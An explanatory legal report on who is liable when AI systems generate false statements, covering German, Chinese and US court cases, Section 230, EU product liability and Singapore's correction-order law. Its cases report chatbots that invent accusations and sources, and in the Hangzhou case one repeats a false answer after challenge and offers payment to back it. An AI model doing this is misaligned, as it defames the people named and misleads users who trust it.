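None of the false-news laws described so far makes clear whether a company is liable when its own model generates a false statement. Britain's offence applies only to senders who know the message is false, platform laws deal mainly with what users post, and duties to mark AI-generated text apply whether or not the text is accurate. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI come closest to an exception. They treat service providers as producers of online content and require them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but they do not provide compensation for every error. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

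People harmed by false AI-generated statements have turned to older laws on defamation, unfair competition and, in Germany, the right of personality, which protects the reputation of companies as well as people. Judges now have to decide whether a sentence that no person wrote counts as a statement by the company that runs the model.

### The company's own words, or a tool's mistake

People who would hold the company liable point out that nobody else composed the false statement. The user only asked a question, and the websites in the training data may contain nothing like the answer. The company chose the data, tuned the model and presented the answer to the public under its own brand, and it earns money because people trust the answers. If the company isn't responsible for the statement, a person whom the model falsely calls a fraudster may have nobody to sue. The company can also stop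 the model from repeating the claim, which the victim can't. A newspaper would not escape a libel claim by showing that a machine wrote its crime reports and was usually right.

The companies' defenders reply that an AI company, unlike a newspaper that chooses its stories, never sees an answer before the user does. No staff could check all the replies of a general chatbot, which takes questions on every subject. The company also warns users on the screen that the model makes mistakes. A user who has seen the warning, typed the question and perhaps pushed the model towards a scandalous answer is well placed to check the answer before repeating it.

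Liability may also lead companies to keep their models from discussing real people at all. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had helped expose. Such a filter prevents false statements about Hood, but it also blocks true information about him and anyone who shares his name.

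### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making several false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results.

In January 2026, two searches for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, each produced a summary that began with "Yes". Between them, the summaries described dubious business practices, subscription traps and invoices based on phone calls that never took place. They also advised readers how to protect themselves and connected the publisher with unrelated businesses. One source they linked to, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

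The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

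#### Why the court treated the summary as Google's statement

German law distinguishes a party that directly causes an infringement from one that only contributes to somebody else's, and it treats the contributor more leniently. A search engine that lists links normally counts as a contributor. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it has no contact with the authors of the pages it lists and because the internet would be practically unusable without search engines.

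The Munich judges gave several reasons for treating Overviews differently. The summary used its own wording and structure, answered the question with a "Yes" and added recommendations. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controls the AI and its algorithms, and could have checked the summary against its sources without contacting anybody. A stricter rule for summaries would also not make search engines unworkable, because people can find their way around the internet with a list of links.

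Google argued that sensible users know to check AI output against the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this rule to headlines, because many people read nothing else. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every summary.

The judges rejected hosting immunity under the EU's Digital Services Act for the same reason, since Google had produced the statement itself. They also considered how extending the rule for search engines to Overviews would affect victims. The publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the claim, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

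#### How far the ruling reaches

The publisher asked for an injunction, not damages, and German law does not require fault for an injunction. A breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The court did not decide whether Google had to check its summaries before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources.

The burden of proof may be a bigger problem for AI companies. Google had to prove that factual claims that seriously damage a reputation were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. Google won on a summary's statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

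The court gave Google little protection on free expression grounds. It classed some of the claims as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it found that an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions, and that Google offers the summaries mainly for commercial reasons.

Google told The Decoder that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That description would fit a summary that accurately repeated a false website, but the Overview in this case joined unrelated companies together. In June, Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December, and for now the ruling is an interim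 decision by a court of first instance. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual.

### Other German rulings

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took nearly the opposite view of the same product. A perfume distributor had objected that Google's AI named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The judges rejected the claim because they thought a reasonably attentive user would see the summary as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write its own content. In their view, the content depended on what third parties had published, and Google did not steer it.

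The two courts disagree about what users think they are reading, but their decisions are compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication. The distributor did not base its case on the summaries being false, and it said it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and warns that the Munich approach could make companies restrict answers too much. It cites the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, which does not treat developers as having authored everything their models produce. This is weak support, because the code covers marking and labelling, not liability for falsehoods. The concern about over-restriction is more serious, but it would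 be limited if companies had to act only after a complaint, a rule the Munich judges were willing to consider.

#### Grok's post about Campact

In an earlier case, the AI posted its answer publicly. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court issued an injunction against xAI without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025).

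The Regional Court of Hamburg held that xAI runs the Grok account and had adopted Grok's statement as its own by presenting it there. The court did not accept that readers discount a post because a machine wrote it. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so users may trust them more. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court could apply ordinary media law because the statement had been published.

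The order has limited value as a precedent. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true, so nobody tested the court's reasoning in argument. The court explained in only two sentences why the company is responsible for its AI's statements. The order also concerned a post on a public account, which is easier to attribute to the account's owner than a reply in a private chat.

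German courts apply similar reasoning to businesses that use a chatbot without having built the model. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its website's chatbot from describing the two managing directors as specialists, a title they did not hold. The judgment was not yet final, according to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026). Under this approach, an injured person could sue a local business instead of the developer.

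### China: reasonable care, but no guarantee of accuracy

The Hangzhou Internet Court was more lenient. In June 2025 a user, Mr Liang, asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. According to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), the chatbot repeated its answer when he objected and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

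CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), which republishes an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the court's reasoning. The court held that the AI's offer of money did not bind the company, because an AI has no legal capacity to make promises and nobody had set it up to make this one. The court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product because it has no stable quality that an inspector could measure, so the company was liable only if it was at fault.

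The court then set a different duty of care for each kind of content. Providers must strictly review toxic and illegal content. For content that is merely inaccurate, they must clearly warn users about the system's limits and apply industry-standard technical measures. When a question involves personal safety or property, they must give a conspicuous warning at the right moment, and services in fields such as healthcare must meet a higher technical standard. Liang lost because the provider had displayed its warnings prominently, completed the required security filings and used several layers of safeguards. Neither side appealed.

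This ruling conflicts less with the Munich one than it seems to. The Munich publisher wanted a company to stop damaging its reputation, a claim that requires no fault under German law, while Liang wanted compensation and had suffered no loss. The Nanjing appeal court held a provider liable for a defamatory falsehood, so its case also involved harm to reputation. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy.

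A weakness of the standard-measures test is that it lets the industry set its own standard. If every chatbot invents campuses at about the same rate, no provider falls below the average.

Chinese courts are harder on companies that build a tool for deception. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports an unfair-competition ruling against two companies whose AI service wrote recommendation posts for a particular social media platform. The platform sued, and the court ordered the companies to pay it 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). The court found that they had not taken reasonable care, given both how the tool worked and what it was for. The developer of a general chatbot could argue that the ruling doesn't apply when a customer uses its product to fill a news site, because the product wasn't built for deception.

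### American defamation suits

An American defamation plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, that the statement reached at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused damage, though the law sometimes presumes the damage. Three suits have tested how these elements apply to AI output.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia because a ChatGPT summary of a real lawsuit included a made-up accusation that he had embezzled money. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had requested the summary in 2023. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who had already settled with Meta, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its models generated accusations that he had committed crimes including sexual assault, and cited news articles that did not exist. Wolf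 River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices.

#### A false statement of fact

OpenAI won summary judgment in May 2025, in part because the judge found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link he supplied, its terms warned of errors, and he had the actual complaint to check the output against. He confirmed within hours that the accusation was false and never published it.

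The Munich judges rejected a similar argument about warnings, but the circumstances differed. Riehl was an experienced user who had seen the chatbot fail minutes earlier. Wolf River's customers were using an ordinary search engine, and the false claim appeared at the top of the page. A warning that defeats Walters's claim may therefore protect Google much less in Minnesota.

#### Publication

A statement is published once one person other than the plaintiff reads it, so a private chat can count as publication. The Georgia judge did not need to rely on this element, but Google did when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case in November 2025. It argued that he had misused developer tools to provoke the false answers and had not identified anyone they misled. This is the strongest version of the argument that the user caused the error, because it is hard to see how a statement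 affects a plaintiff's reputation if he or his supporters extracted the only known copies. The argument is weak against Wolf River, which alleges that customers found the claim through normal searches.

#### Fault

Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge treated Walters as a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the accusation. He also lost under the lower standard of negligence, because the judge would not infer carelessness from ChatGPT's mistakes alone and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently.

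Repeated complaints could help a plaintiff prove that an AI company knew its model's statements were false. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the false answers long before he sued. If its models kept making the same accusation afterwards, he could argue that Google knew it was false. Wolf River would have less to prove if the court treats it as a private company, because Minnesota law would then require it to show only negligence to recover actual losses.

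#### Damage

Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Starbuck is asking for at least $15 million. Wolf River is claiming more than $100 million and says customers cancelled contracts. Evidence of that kind is unusually concrete for a defamation case, which makes Wolf River's suit the most promising of the three.

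Arbitration can also keep such claims out of court. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine combined information about him with information about a man of almost the same name who had been convicted in a terrorism case. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because of Microsoft's terms of service. By the end of 2025 no American court had held an AI developer liable for defamation over its model's output.

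### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Congress defined an information content provider in 1996 as anyone responsible, wholly or partly, for creating or developing the information. A platform that hosts a user's lie is immune because the user created it. A company that helped create the lie can also count as a content provider, and then it has no immunity for that statement.

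Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California denied immunity to a flat-sharing website for questions about sex, sexual orientation and children that it required users to answer. Under this test, a chatbot that invents an accusation in response to an innocent question seems to contribute everything that makes the accusation unlawful.

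The precedent most favorable to AI companies is a 2016 decision about Google's search snippets. A snippet had placed a man's name directly after a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from a different case. The appeals court held that Google was immune because it had only displayed text from someone else's website. A company could argue that an AI summary is a longer snippet. That argument is strong when the model summarizes a source accurately but weak when it adds a claim that no source contains, which is the point the Munich judges weighed most heavily.

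Some judges have doubted that Section 230 protects a service's own output. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select other people's content and would not be protected, though his remark has no legal force. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and fell outside Section 230. That reasoning would apply more easily to sentences a company's model has written. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the Walters case, so the Georgia ruling leaves the issue open.

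Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to remove Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would let people harmed by AI systems sue under product liability law. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

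Removing Section 230 immunity would not create a new claim. A plaintiff would still have to prove fault. Walters lost on the ordinary elements of defamation, and Section 230 played no part in the decision.

### When a false story names nobody

Defamation law and the right of personality protect people and firms that a statement identifies. The Munich court checked that at least one of the summaries named each company before it considered Google's liability. A false report that a reservoir is contaminated can frighten a whole town without naming anybody or putting any resident's reputation at stake.

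The bottling firm lost $100,000, but the item did not mention the firm. American courts require a statement to be "of and concerning" the plaintiff, and the firm probably could not meet that test just because readers worked out that it might use the same water. A separate claim for false statements about a company's goods usually requires proof that the defendant knew the statements were false or acted recklessly.

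The water supplier is easier to identify, and a private supplier might be able to sue. If the town owns the reservoir, English and American law would both bar it from suing for defamation, because governments could use such suits to silence criticism. That rule protects journalists who report real contamination, but it also means that the body with the best evidence that the story is false may have no claim against the company whose AI repeated it.

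#### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. By contrast, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads the Hangzhou ruling in China as excluding generative AI from strict product liability.

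The directive still gives the bottling firm no remedy, so the firm would have to rely on national law. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but the directive's preamble excludes purely financial loss.

A resident has a better chance if she believes the platform's assistant, stops using the tap, drinks from an untested well and falls ill. Her illness is a kind of damage the law covers, but she must also show that the software was defective, and the preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes.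 The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

An AI developer could rely on that decision, but the resident could answer that she is complaining about software that invents warnings or repeats them unchecked, not about information that someone wrote and the software merely passed on. The directive does not resolve this, so the national courts and eventually the Court of Justice will have to.

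#### If the story had named the bottling firm

If the item had instead falsely reported that this particular firm was selling contaminated water, the firm could ask a German court to order the platform to stop its assistant from repeating the claim. The Munich reasoning would help the firm less than it helped the publisher, because the assistant was passing on what a website had reported rather than making a new connection. But after a complaint and a clean laboratory report, the platform would have difficulty defending another repetition.

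In the United States the platform would have a fair argument for immunity, because the item came from another content provider, the operator's website. The developer of the chatbot that wrote the item would have a weaker argument, because its model invented the contamination. But the firm would need to persuade a court that the developer published the item. The chatbot delivered the text to one customer, who did not read it, and the public saw it only because his website posted it automatically. A court might still hold the developer responsible if it could foresee that customers would publish the output. The firm would then have to prove fault, with no evidence that anyone at the developer had seen the story.

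The firm might also recover little from the platform. If the platform's assistant repeated the claim to 30,000 people and the original item reached three million, the assistant accounts for about 1% of the audience. A court that divided the $100,000 in that proportion would award the firm roughly $1,000, far less than the lawsuit would cost.

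## The case for letting governments order corrections

A lawsuit over a false story takes months, and damages cannot help a town where the story has already led people to stop drinking the water. A correction order is meant to correct what readers believe, and an official can issue one without first going to court or proving that anyone was at fault. Issuing one requires a truth-determination power, which is the legal authority of an official or public body to decide whether a statement is true or false.

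Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets government ministers order corrections. It has been in force since October 2019, so its defenders can cite its record as well as theoretical arguments.

### Why a minister decides first

The law grew out of a parliamentary select committee that held eight days of hearings in March 2018. Eight of its ten members belonged to the governing People's Action Party. The committee concluded that measures against online falsehoods had to work within hours, before a story went viral.

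According to extracts in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021), the law minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament in 2019 that the bill would "support the infrastructure of fact", meaning the shared facts that public debate relies on. He cited a survey in which 91% of Singaporeans failed to spot at least one of five false headlines. That result is compatible with respondents spotting most of the false headlines. If each respondent had a 62% chance of spotting any one headline, about 91% would miss at least one.

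The Ministry of Law's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, an official summary, gives four reasons for letting a minister act before a court does. The first is speed, because a minister can act sooner than a court. The second is accountability, because a minister faces political consequences for a bad decision, while an independent body would hold power without answering for how it used it. The third is cost, because if courts decided first, the government would have to sue even people who would willingly add a correction. The fourth is competence, because voters elect ministers to judge the public interest.

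The best of these arguments is that governments can act faster than courts. One of the ministry's examples of a harmful falsehood is a claim that causes huge losses at a bank, and depositors can empty their accounts in an afternoon. Courts can move faster than they usually do. For example, French judges have had 48 hours since 2018 to rule on certain false claims in the three months before a national election. But if the reservoir story got its three million views within a day, it reached its whole audience before a 48-hour deadline would have passed.

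The argument from competence supports letting a government decide whether a correction would serve the public interest, which is a political judgement, but not whether a claim is false. Whether a reservoir is contaminated, for example, is a question of evidence, and courts deal with such questions every day. Accountability is a weak safeguard in Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959.

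Defenders also stress that the main remedy is mild. Under a correction order, the "falsehood can stay up", in the ministry's words, so readers can compare it with the correction. The person who posted it does not get a criminal record.

### What counts as a false statement of fact

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) sets two conditions for an order. Someone must have communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister must believe that an order is in the public interest.

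The Act defines a statement of fact as anything a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact, whether in words, pictures or sound. It does not distinguish between human and machine authors. It treats a statement as false if it is false or misleading, wholly or in part, on its own or in context.

The Ministry of Law's *How the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act Applies* uses examples to distinguish fact from opinion. Calling a tax rate too high is an opinion, but saying the rate is 10% when it is not is a false statement. A professor who argues from real studies that the death penalty does not deter crime is also giving an opinion. If the studies do not exist, the statement is false. Chatbots sometimes invent studies, so an opinion article written by one could fall under the Act without its publisher noticing.

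A true statement can count as false because of what it leaves out. The ministry's example is a report that a man was convicted of a crime, with no mention that an appeal court overturned the conviction.

The list of public interests covers security, public health and safety, public finances, relations with other countries, elections, hatred between groups and public confidence in the government. The last is the most open to abuse, because both accurate and false criticism lower confidence in a government, and the minister decides which criticism is false.

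### The orders and how often ministers have used them

Any minister can instruct the POFMA Office, the agency that administers the Act, and the office must obey. The Act calls a correction order a "correction direction". The table lists the main measures, with totals from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Who receives it | What it requires | Times used |
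|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Person who communicated the statement | Put up a notice; the original can stay | 146 |
| Stop communication direction | Person who communicated the statement | Make it unavailable in Singapore | 0 |
| Targeted correction direction | Platform | Show a notice to users who open the item | 39 |
| Disabling direction | Platform | Block the item in Singapore | 0 |
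| General correction direction | Large platforms, newspapers, broadcasters, telecom companies | Carry a correction to their users or readers generally | 5 |
| Account restriction direction | Large platforms | Restrict fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet access provider | Block a site, for example after its owner defies a direction | 5 |
| Declaration | Site with three corrected falsehoods within six months | Warn visitors; the owner may not profit from the site | 10 notices |
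| Access disabling order | Platform | Block a declared site that breaks its conditions | 3 |

A person can receive a correction order even if they are abroad or did not know the statement was false, and they must pay the cost of complying. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An individual can be jailed for up to 12 months and fined up to S$20,000, and a company can be fined up to S$500,000. A platform that ignores an order can be fined up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it fails to comply after conviction.

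Ministers have never ordered anyone to remove a single item, which supports the claim that correction is the main tool. But eight orders have blocked sites or pages. In February 2020 Facebook had to block a page called States Times Review for users in Singapore after the page's editor, who lived abroad, refused to carry the required notices. Blocking a page hides its accurate posts along with the false ones. When someone refuses to carry a notice, a minister can instead order the platform to attach it and leave the original up, as the government did with an earlier States Times Review post in November 2019.

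### The criminal offence and its provisions on bots

Correction orders do not depend on what the recipient knew, but the offence in section 7 applies only to someone who communicates a false statement of fact "knowing or having reason to believe" that it is false and that it is likely to harm one of the listed interests. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of S$50,000, or ten years and S$100,000 if the person used a bot or a fake account to speed up the statement's spread.

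The ministry's summary describes the offence more narrowly than the statute does. According to the summary, prosecutors must prove subjective knowledge, but the statute's phrase "having reason to believe" could include someone who ignored strong signs that a story was invented. The scope of that phrase would matter a great deal to careless publishers of AI text.

Section 8 makes it a separate offence to make or alter a bot intending to communicate a false statement or to enable others to do so. A bot is any program made to run automated tasks, so the definition covers software that posts a chatbot's articles. The intention requirement protects developers of general chatbots, who can foresee that their chatbots will produce some falsehoods but do not build them to do so.

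### Appeals and the 2021 ruling

Someone who objects to a correction order must first ask the same minister to change or cancel it. If the minister refuses, the recipient can go to the High Court, which can hear the case as early as nine days after the application to the minister. The order stays in force in the meantime.

The High Court can set the order aside only if the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. To contest whether the correction served the public interest, the recipient has to seek judicial review instead, in which a court considers whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether it would have made the same choice.

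Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, heard two appeals together. One came from the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party that had posted claims about employment, and the other from The Online Citizen, a news site that had reported a Malaysian group's allegations about how Singapore carries out executions. The government argued that the constitution does not protect a statement once a minister has identified it as false. The court called this untenable, because "the Minister may, after all, be mistaken", and held that the statement keeps its protection at least until a court finds it false.

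That helped the appellants less than it might seem. The judges also held that a correction order does not restrict free speech, since recipients can keep the original text and add an accurate note that they are challenging the order. They upheld the Act and set out five questions for later cases:

1. What did the minister mean by the statement identified as false?
2. Does the material make that statement, as an appreciable part of its likely audience in Singapore, or a particular class of it, would read it?
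3. Is it a statement of fact?
4. Is it false or misleading?
5. Did the recipient communicate it in Singapore?

The second question usually favours the minister. In a defamation case the court settles on one correct meaning, but here one false reading is enough for the minister if it is reasonable, even if another reasonable reading is true. The opposition party still won a partial victory on this question. The minister had taken its claim about falling employment among locals to include permanent residents, but the court found that the party had written only about citizens, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional-law blog.

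The ministry had issued that order in December 2019, and the court set part of it aside in October 2021. The ministry issued a new order to cover that part on the day of the judgment.

The Court of Appeal also put the burden of proof on the person making the statement, Malay Mail (2021) reported. One High Court judge had taken the same view, but another had put the burden on the minister. This may not matter much for a claim about water quality, because an independent laboratory can test a sample. It matters more when the evidence is in government files, a difficulty that the opposition politician Sylvia Lim raised when parliament debated the bill.

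### Who has received the orders

The 92 cases up to July 2026 average about 14 a year. Of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 concerned Covid-19. In January 2020, for example, an online forum had to show all its users a correction after somebody posted that the virus had killed a man in Singapore. The forum had already removed the post, but that alone would not have told people who had read it that the claim was false.

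The first order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had criticised the state's investment companies. Later recipients include opposition parties, activists against the death penalty and independent news sites, but also the broadcaster CNA. According to Abbas and colleagues, ministers' repeated orders against the same few recipients have led to worries that they apply the Act selectively and increase the pressure over time.

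Recent cases fit that description. In June 2026 the government said it would declare two more websites, one of them an alternate site of The Online Citizen, for what it called "persistent communication of falsehoods" (CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026)). In October the activist Kokila Annamalai contested a charge of defying a correction order, in the first trial on such a charge (CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026)).

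The clustering could mean that ministers pursue their critics, or that a few outlets publish more falsehoods than others. The official totals cannot settle this because they omit the falsehoods that ministers chose to leave alone. In October 2026, for example, a member of parliament asked why there was no correction of a false report that Israeli visitors had discussed the death penalty with Singaporean officials. Shanmugam replied that a falsehood must also meet the public-interest threshold.

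The official totals also do not classify cases by how the falsehood was made, so they do not show whether any involved AI-generated content. The account restriction direction, which was designed for bots and fake accounts, remains unused.

### Singapore's ban on fake election candidates

A 2024 amendment to Singapore's election law avoids much of the dispute over truth by banning only online election advertising that contains a realistic but false depiction of a candidate, such as a video of her admitting to a bribe when she never said the words. The ban applies from the formal start of an election until polls close, and covers older editing techniques as well as AI.

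The official has to decide whether the candidate said or did what the material shows, not whether her policies are good or her record is honest. The candidate usually knows whether she did. She might disown a genuine recording that embarrasses her, so the law also makes it an offence to submit a false or misleading declaration about the material.

The ban is narrow. Abbas and colleagues mention a video of the late prime minister Lee Kuan Yew that circulated before the 2025 election. The ban would not cover such a video because he was not a candidate. It probably would not cover an invented quotation in a written article either, because plain text does not realistically depict anybody. Ministers' correction powers could still apply to both.

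### How common these powers are

Abbas and colleagues found that 104 of the 409 instruments they studied (25%) include powers to determine what is true. Ministers or administrative bodies commonly make the first decision and courts generally review it later, though in some civil-law countries a court decides from the start.

Legislators often pair the power with a right to judicial review or appeal. Among the instruments that the researchers could code clearly, 68 of the 97 that confer the power (70%) expressly provide for review or appeal, compared with 96 of the 240 that do not confer it (40%). Legislators may worry more about abuse when they give officials this much discretion, or longer and more detailed laws may spell out both more powers and more appeals. General constitutional law can allow review where a statute does not mention it, and an express right gives little protection if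 judges are not independent.

That last point matters a great deal, because countries with correction powers have a median score of -0.38 on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, compared with 0.05 for countries without them. The gap for truth-determination powers is similar. Singapore scores far higher than either median, so its experience is a poor guide to how these powers would work in most countries that have them. Even in countries with an independent judiciary, courts have found fault with some versions of these powers. Indian judges, for example, struck down a fact-checking unit.

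### The reservoir story under Singapore's Act

Suppose the reservoir and all three million viewers are in Singapore. The claim that the water is contaminated is a statement of fact, a laboratory can show it is false, and public health is one of the listed interests. The minister responsible for water could order a correction as soon as the test results arrived.

The operator's failure to read the item would not protect him. If he lived abroad and ignored the order, the minister could order the platform to add a correction. Suppose the views arrive at 125,000 an hour, the minister acts four hours after publication and the platform adds the notice two hours later. By then 750,000 people have seen the story without a correction, and the other 2.25 million will see it with one. If the platform is one of the large services that the government has listed for stricter duties, the minister can also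 make it send the correction to the first 750,000. An Indian removal order would stop the story from spreading but would not correct it for those readers.

The Act is harder to apply to the platform's AI assistant. Under the Act, a company does not communicate a statement merely by giving users access to other people's material. But a sentence the assistant generates is arguably not other people's material, so the minister might be able to order the platform to correct it directly, as the communicator.

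The operator probably did not commit the section 7 offence, because knowing that chatbots make mistakes did not give him reason to believe that this story was false. The correction order would give him that reason, so reposting the story after receiving it could be a crime. The bottling firm could not recover its $100,000 loss under the Act, although a correction in the first few hours might have prevented much of it.

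### A disputed claim about government spending

Now suppose the same website publishes an AI-written article claiming that a new stadium cost taxpayers S$900 million. The government's figure is S$600 million. The article's total includes the land and the interest on the loans, but the chatbot didn't say so.

Under the ministry's guidance, an unusual figure counts as opinion if the writer explains the method behind it, but can be misleading otherwise. The minister who announced the S$600 million could therefore treat the article as false, on the ground that it damages public finances or confidence in the government. The website would have to display the minister's correction at its own expense. To have it removed, the operator would first have to apply to the same minister, and then prove in court that his own figure was not misleading, for which he might need accounts that only the government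 holds.

The minister in the reservoir case has a strong reason to get the facts right, because people will drink the water. In the stadium case, the minister is defending his own reputation, and the dispute is over which costs to count. A correction is also less urgent there, because nobody will fall ill if the dispute lasts a month.

Parliament recognised a version of this conflict when it passed the Act, which transfers ministers' powers during an election to alternate authorities, in practice senior civil servants. A similar rule could apply at all times to claims about the government itself. Alternatively, a minister could order a correction at once, but the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days. This would keep the speed that defenders value, and at about 14 cases a year it would not overburden the courts.

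## The civil-liberties case against state power to define misinformation

Civil-liberties lawyers tend to see the stadium dispute as typical and the reservoir story as an exception. Most claims that embarrass a government concern its budgets, police, wars or elections, which laboratories can't test. They therefore object to any government power to determine what is true, even when a particular order looks sensible.

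Opponents of letting the state define misinformation include ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, the UN's independent special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group in New York that tracks imprisoned reporters. In the United States, lawyers making this case rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. One of their briefs, Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), urges a federal appeals court not to make government "the arbiter of truth in political debate".

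The UN's rapporteurs accept that a state may punish some falsehoods under strict conditions, while many American lawyers think hardly any political falsehood should be illegal.

### Four separate claims

Critics say that terms such as "false news" and "misleading" give no fair warning of what the law prohibits. A publisher can't know in advance whether an official will call an accurate article misleading because of something it left out.

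Civil libertarians also object that officials end up judging claims about themselves. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making false statements after he warned colleagues about cases of SARS. The disease was actually Covid-19, which is related to SARS, but his warning of danger was correct. The authorities who called his message false had reason to fear embarrassment over an outbreak.

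Civil libertarians also argue that people will censor themselves. Suppose an editor has 20 corruption stories and is 95% sure of each. She should expect one to be wrong. If that one could send her to prison, she may drop all 20, and readers lose 19 accurate stories. This self-censorship leaves no court record because no prosecutor has to act.

Finally, these powers can outlast the government that created them. Malaysia adopted an Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before an election, and police investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, under it. He won, but the defeated coalition still controlled the upper house and blocked his first attempt at repeal, so the Act survived until late 2019. In March 2021 a later government used emergency powers to create a similar offence for false news about Covid-19. Abbas and colleagues found that such laws rarely have expiry dates, except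 those passed during the pandemic.

A law can be open to one of these objections and not the others. A precisely worded law can still let a minister judge his own critics, and an independent court can apply an offence so vague that no one can tell how to obey it.

### The test in Article 19(3)

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information of all kinds. It has no general exception for false information. Article 19(3) allows governments to restrict this freedom only if they meet three conditions, which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained in a 2011 commentary.

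1. **Legality.** The restriction must be in a law that people can find and that is precise enough for them to adjust their behaviour. The law must not give officials unlimited discretion.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
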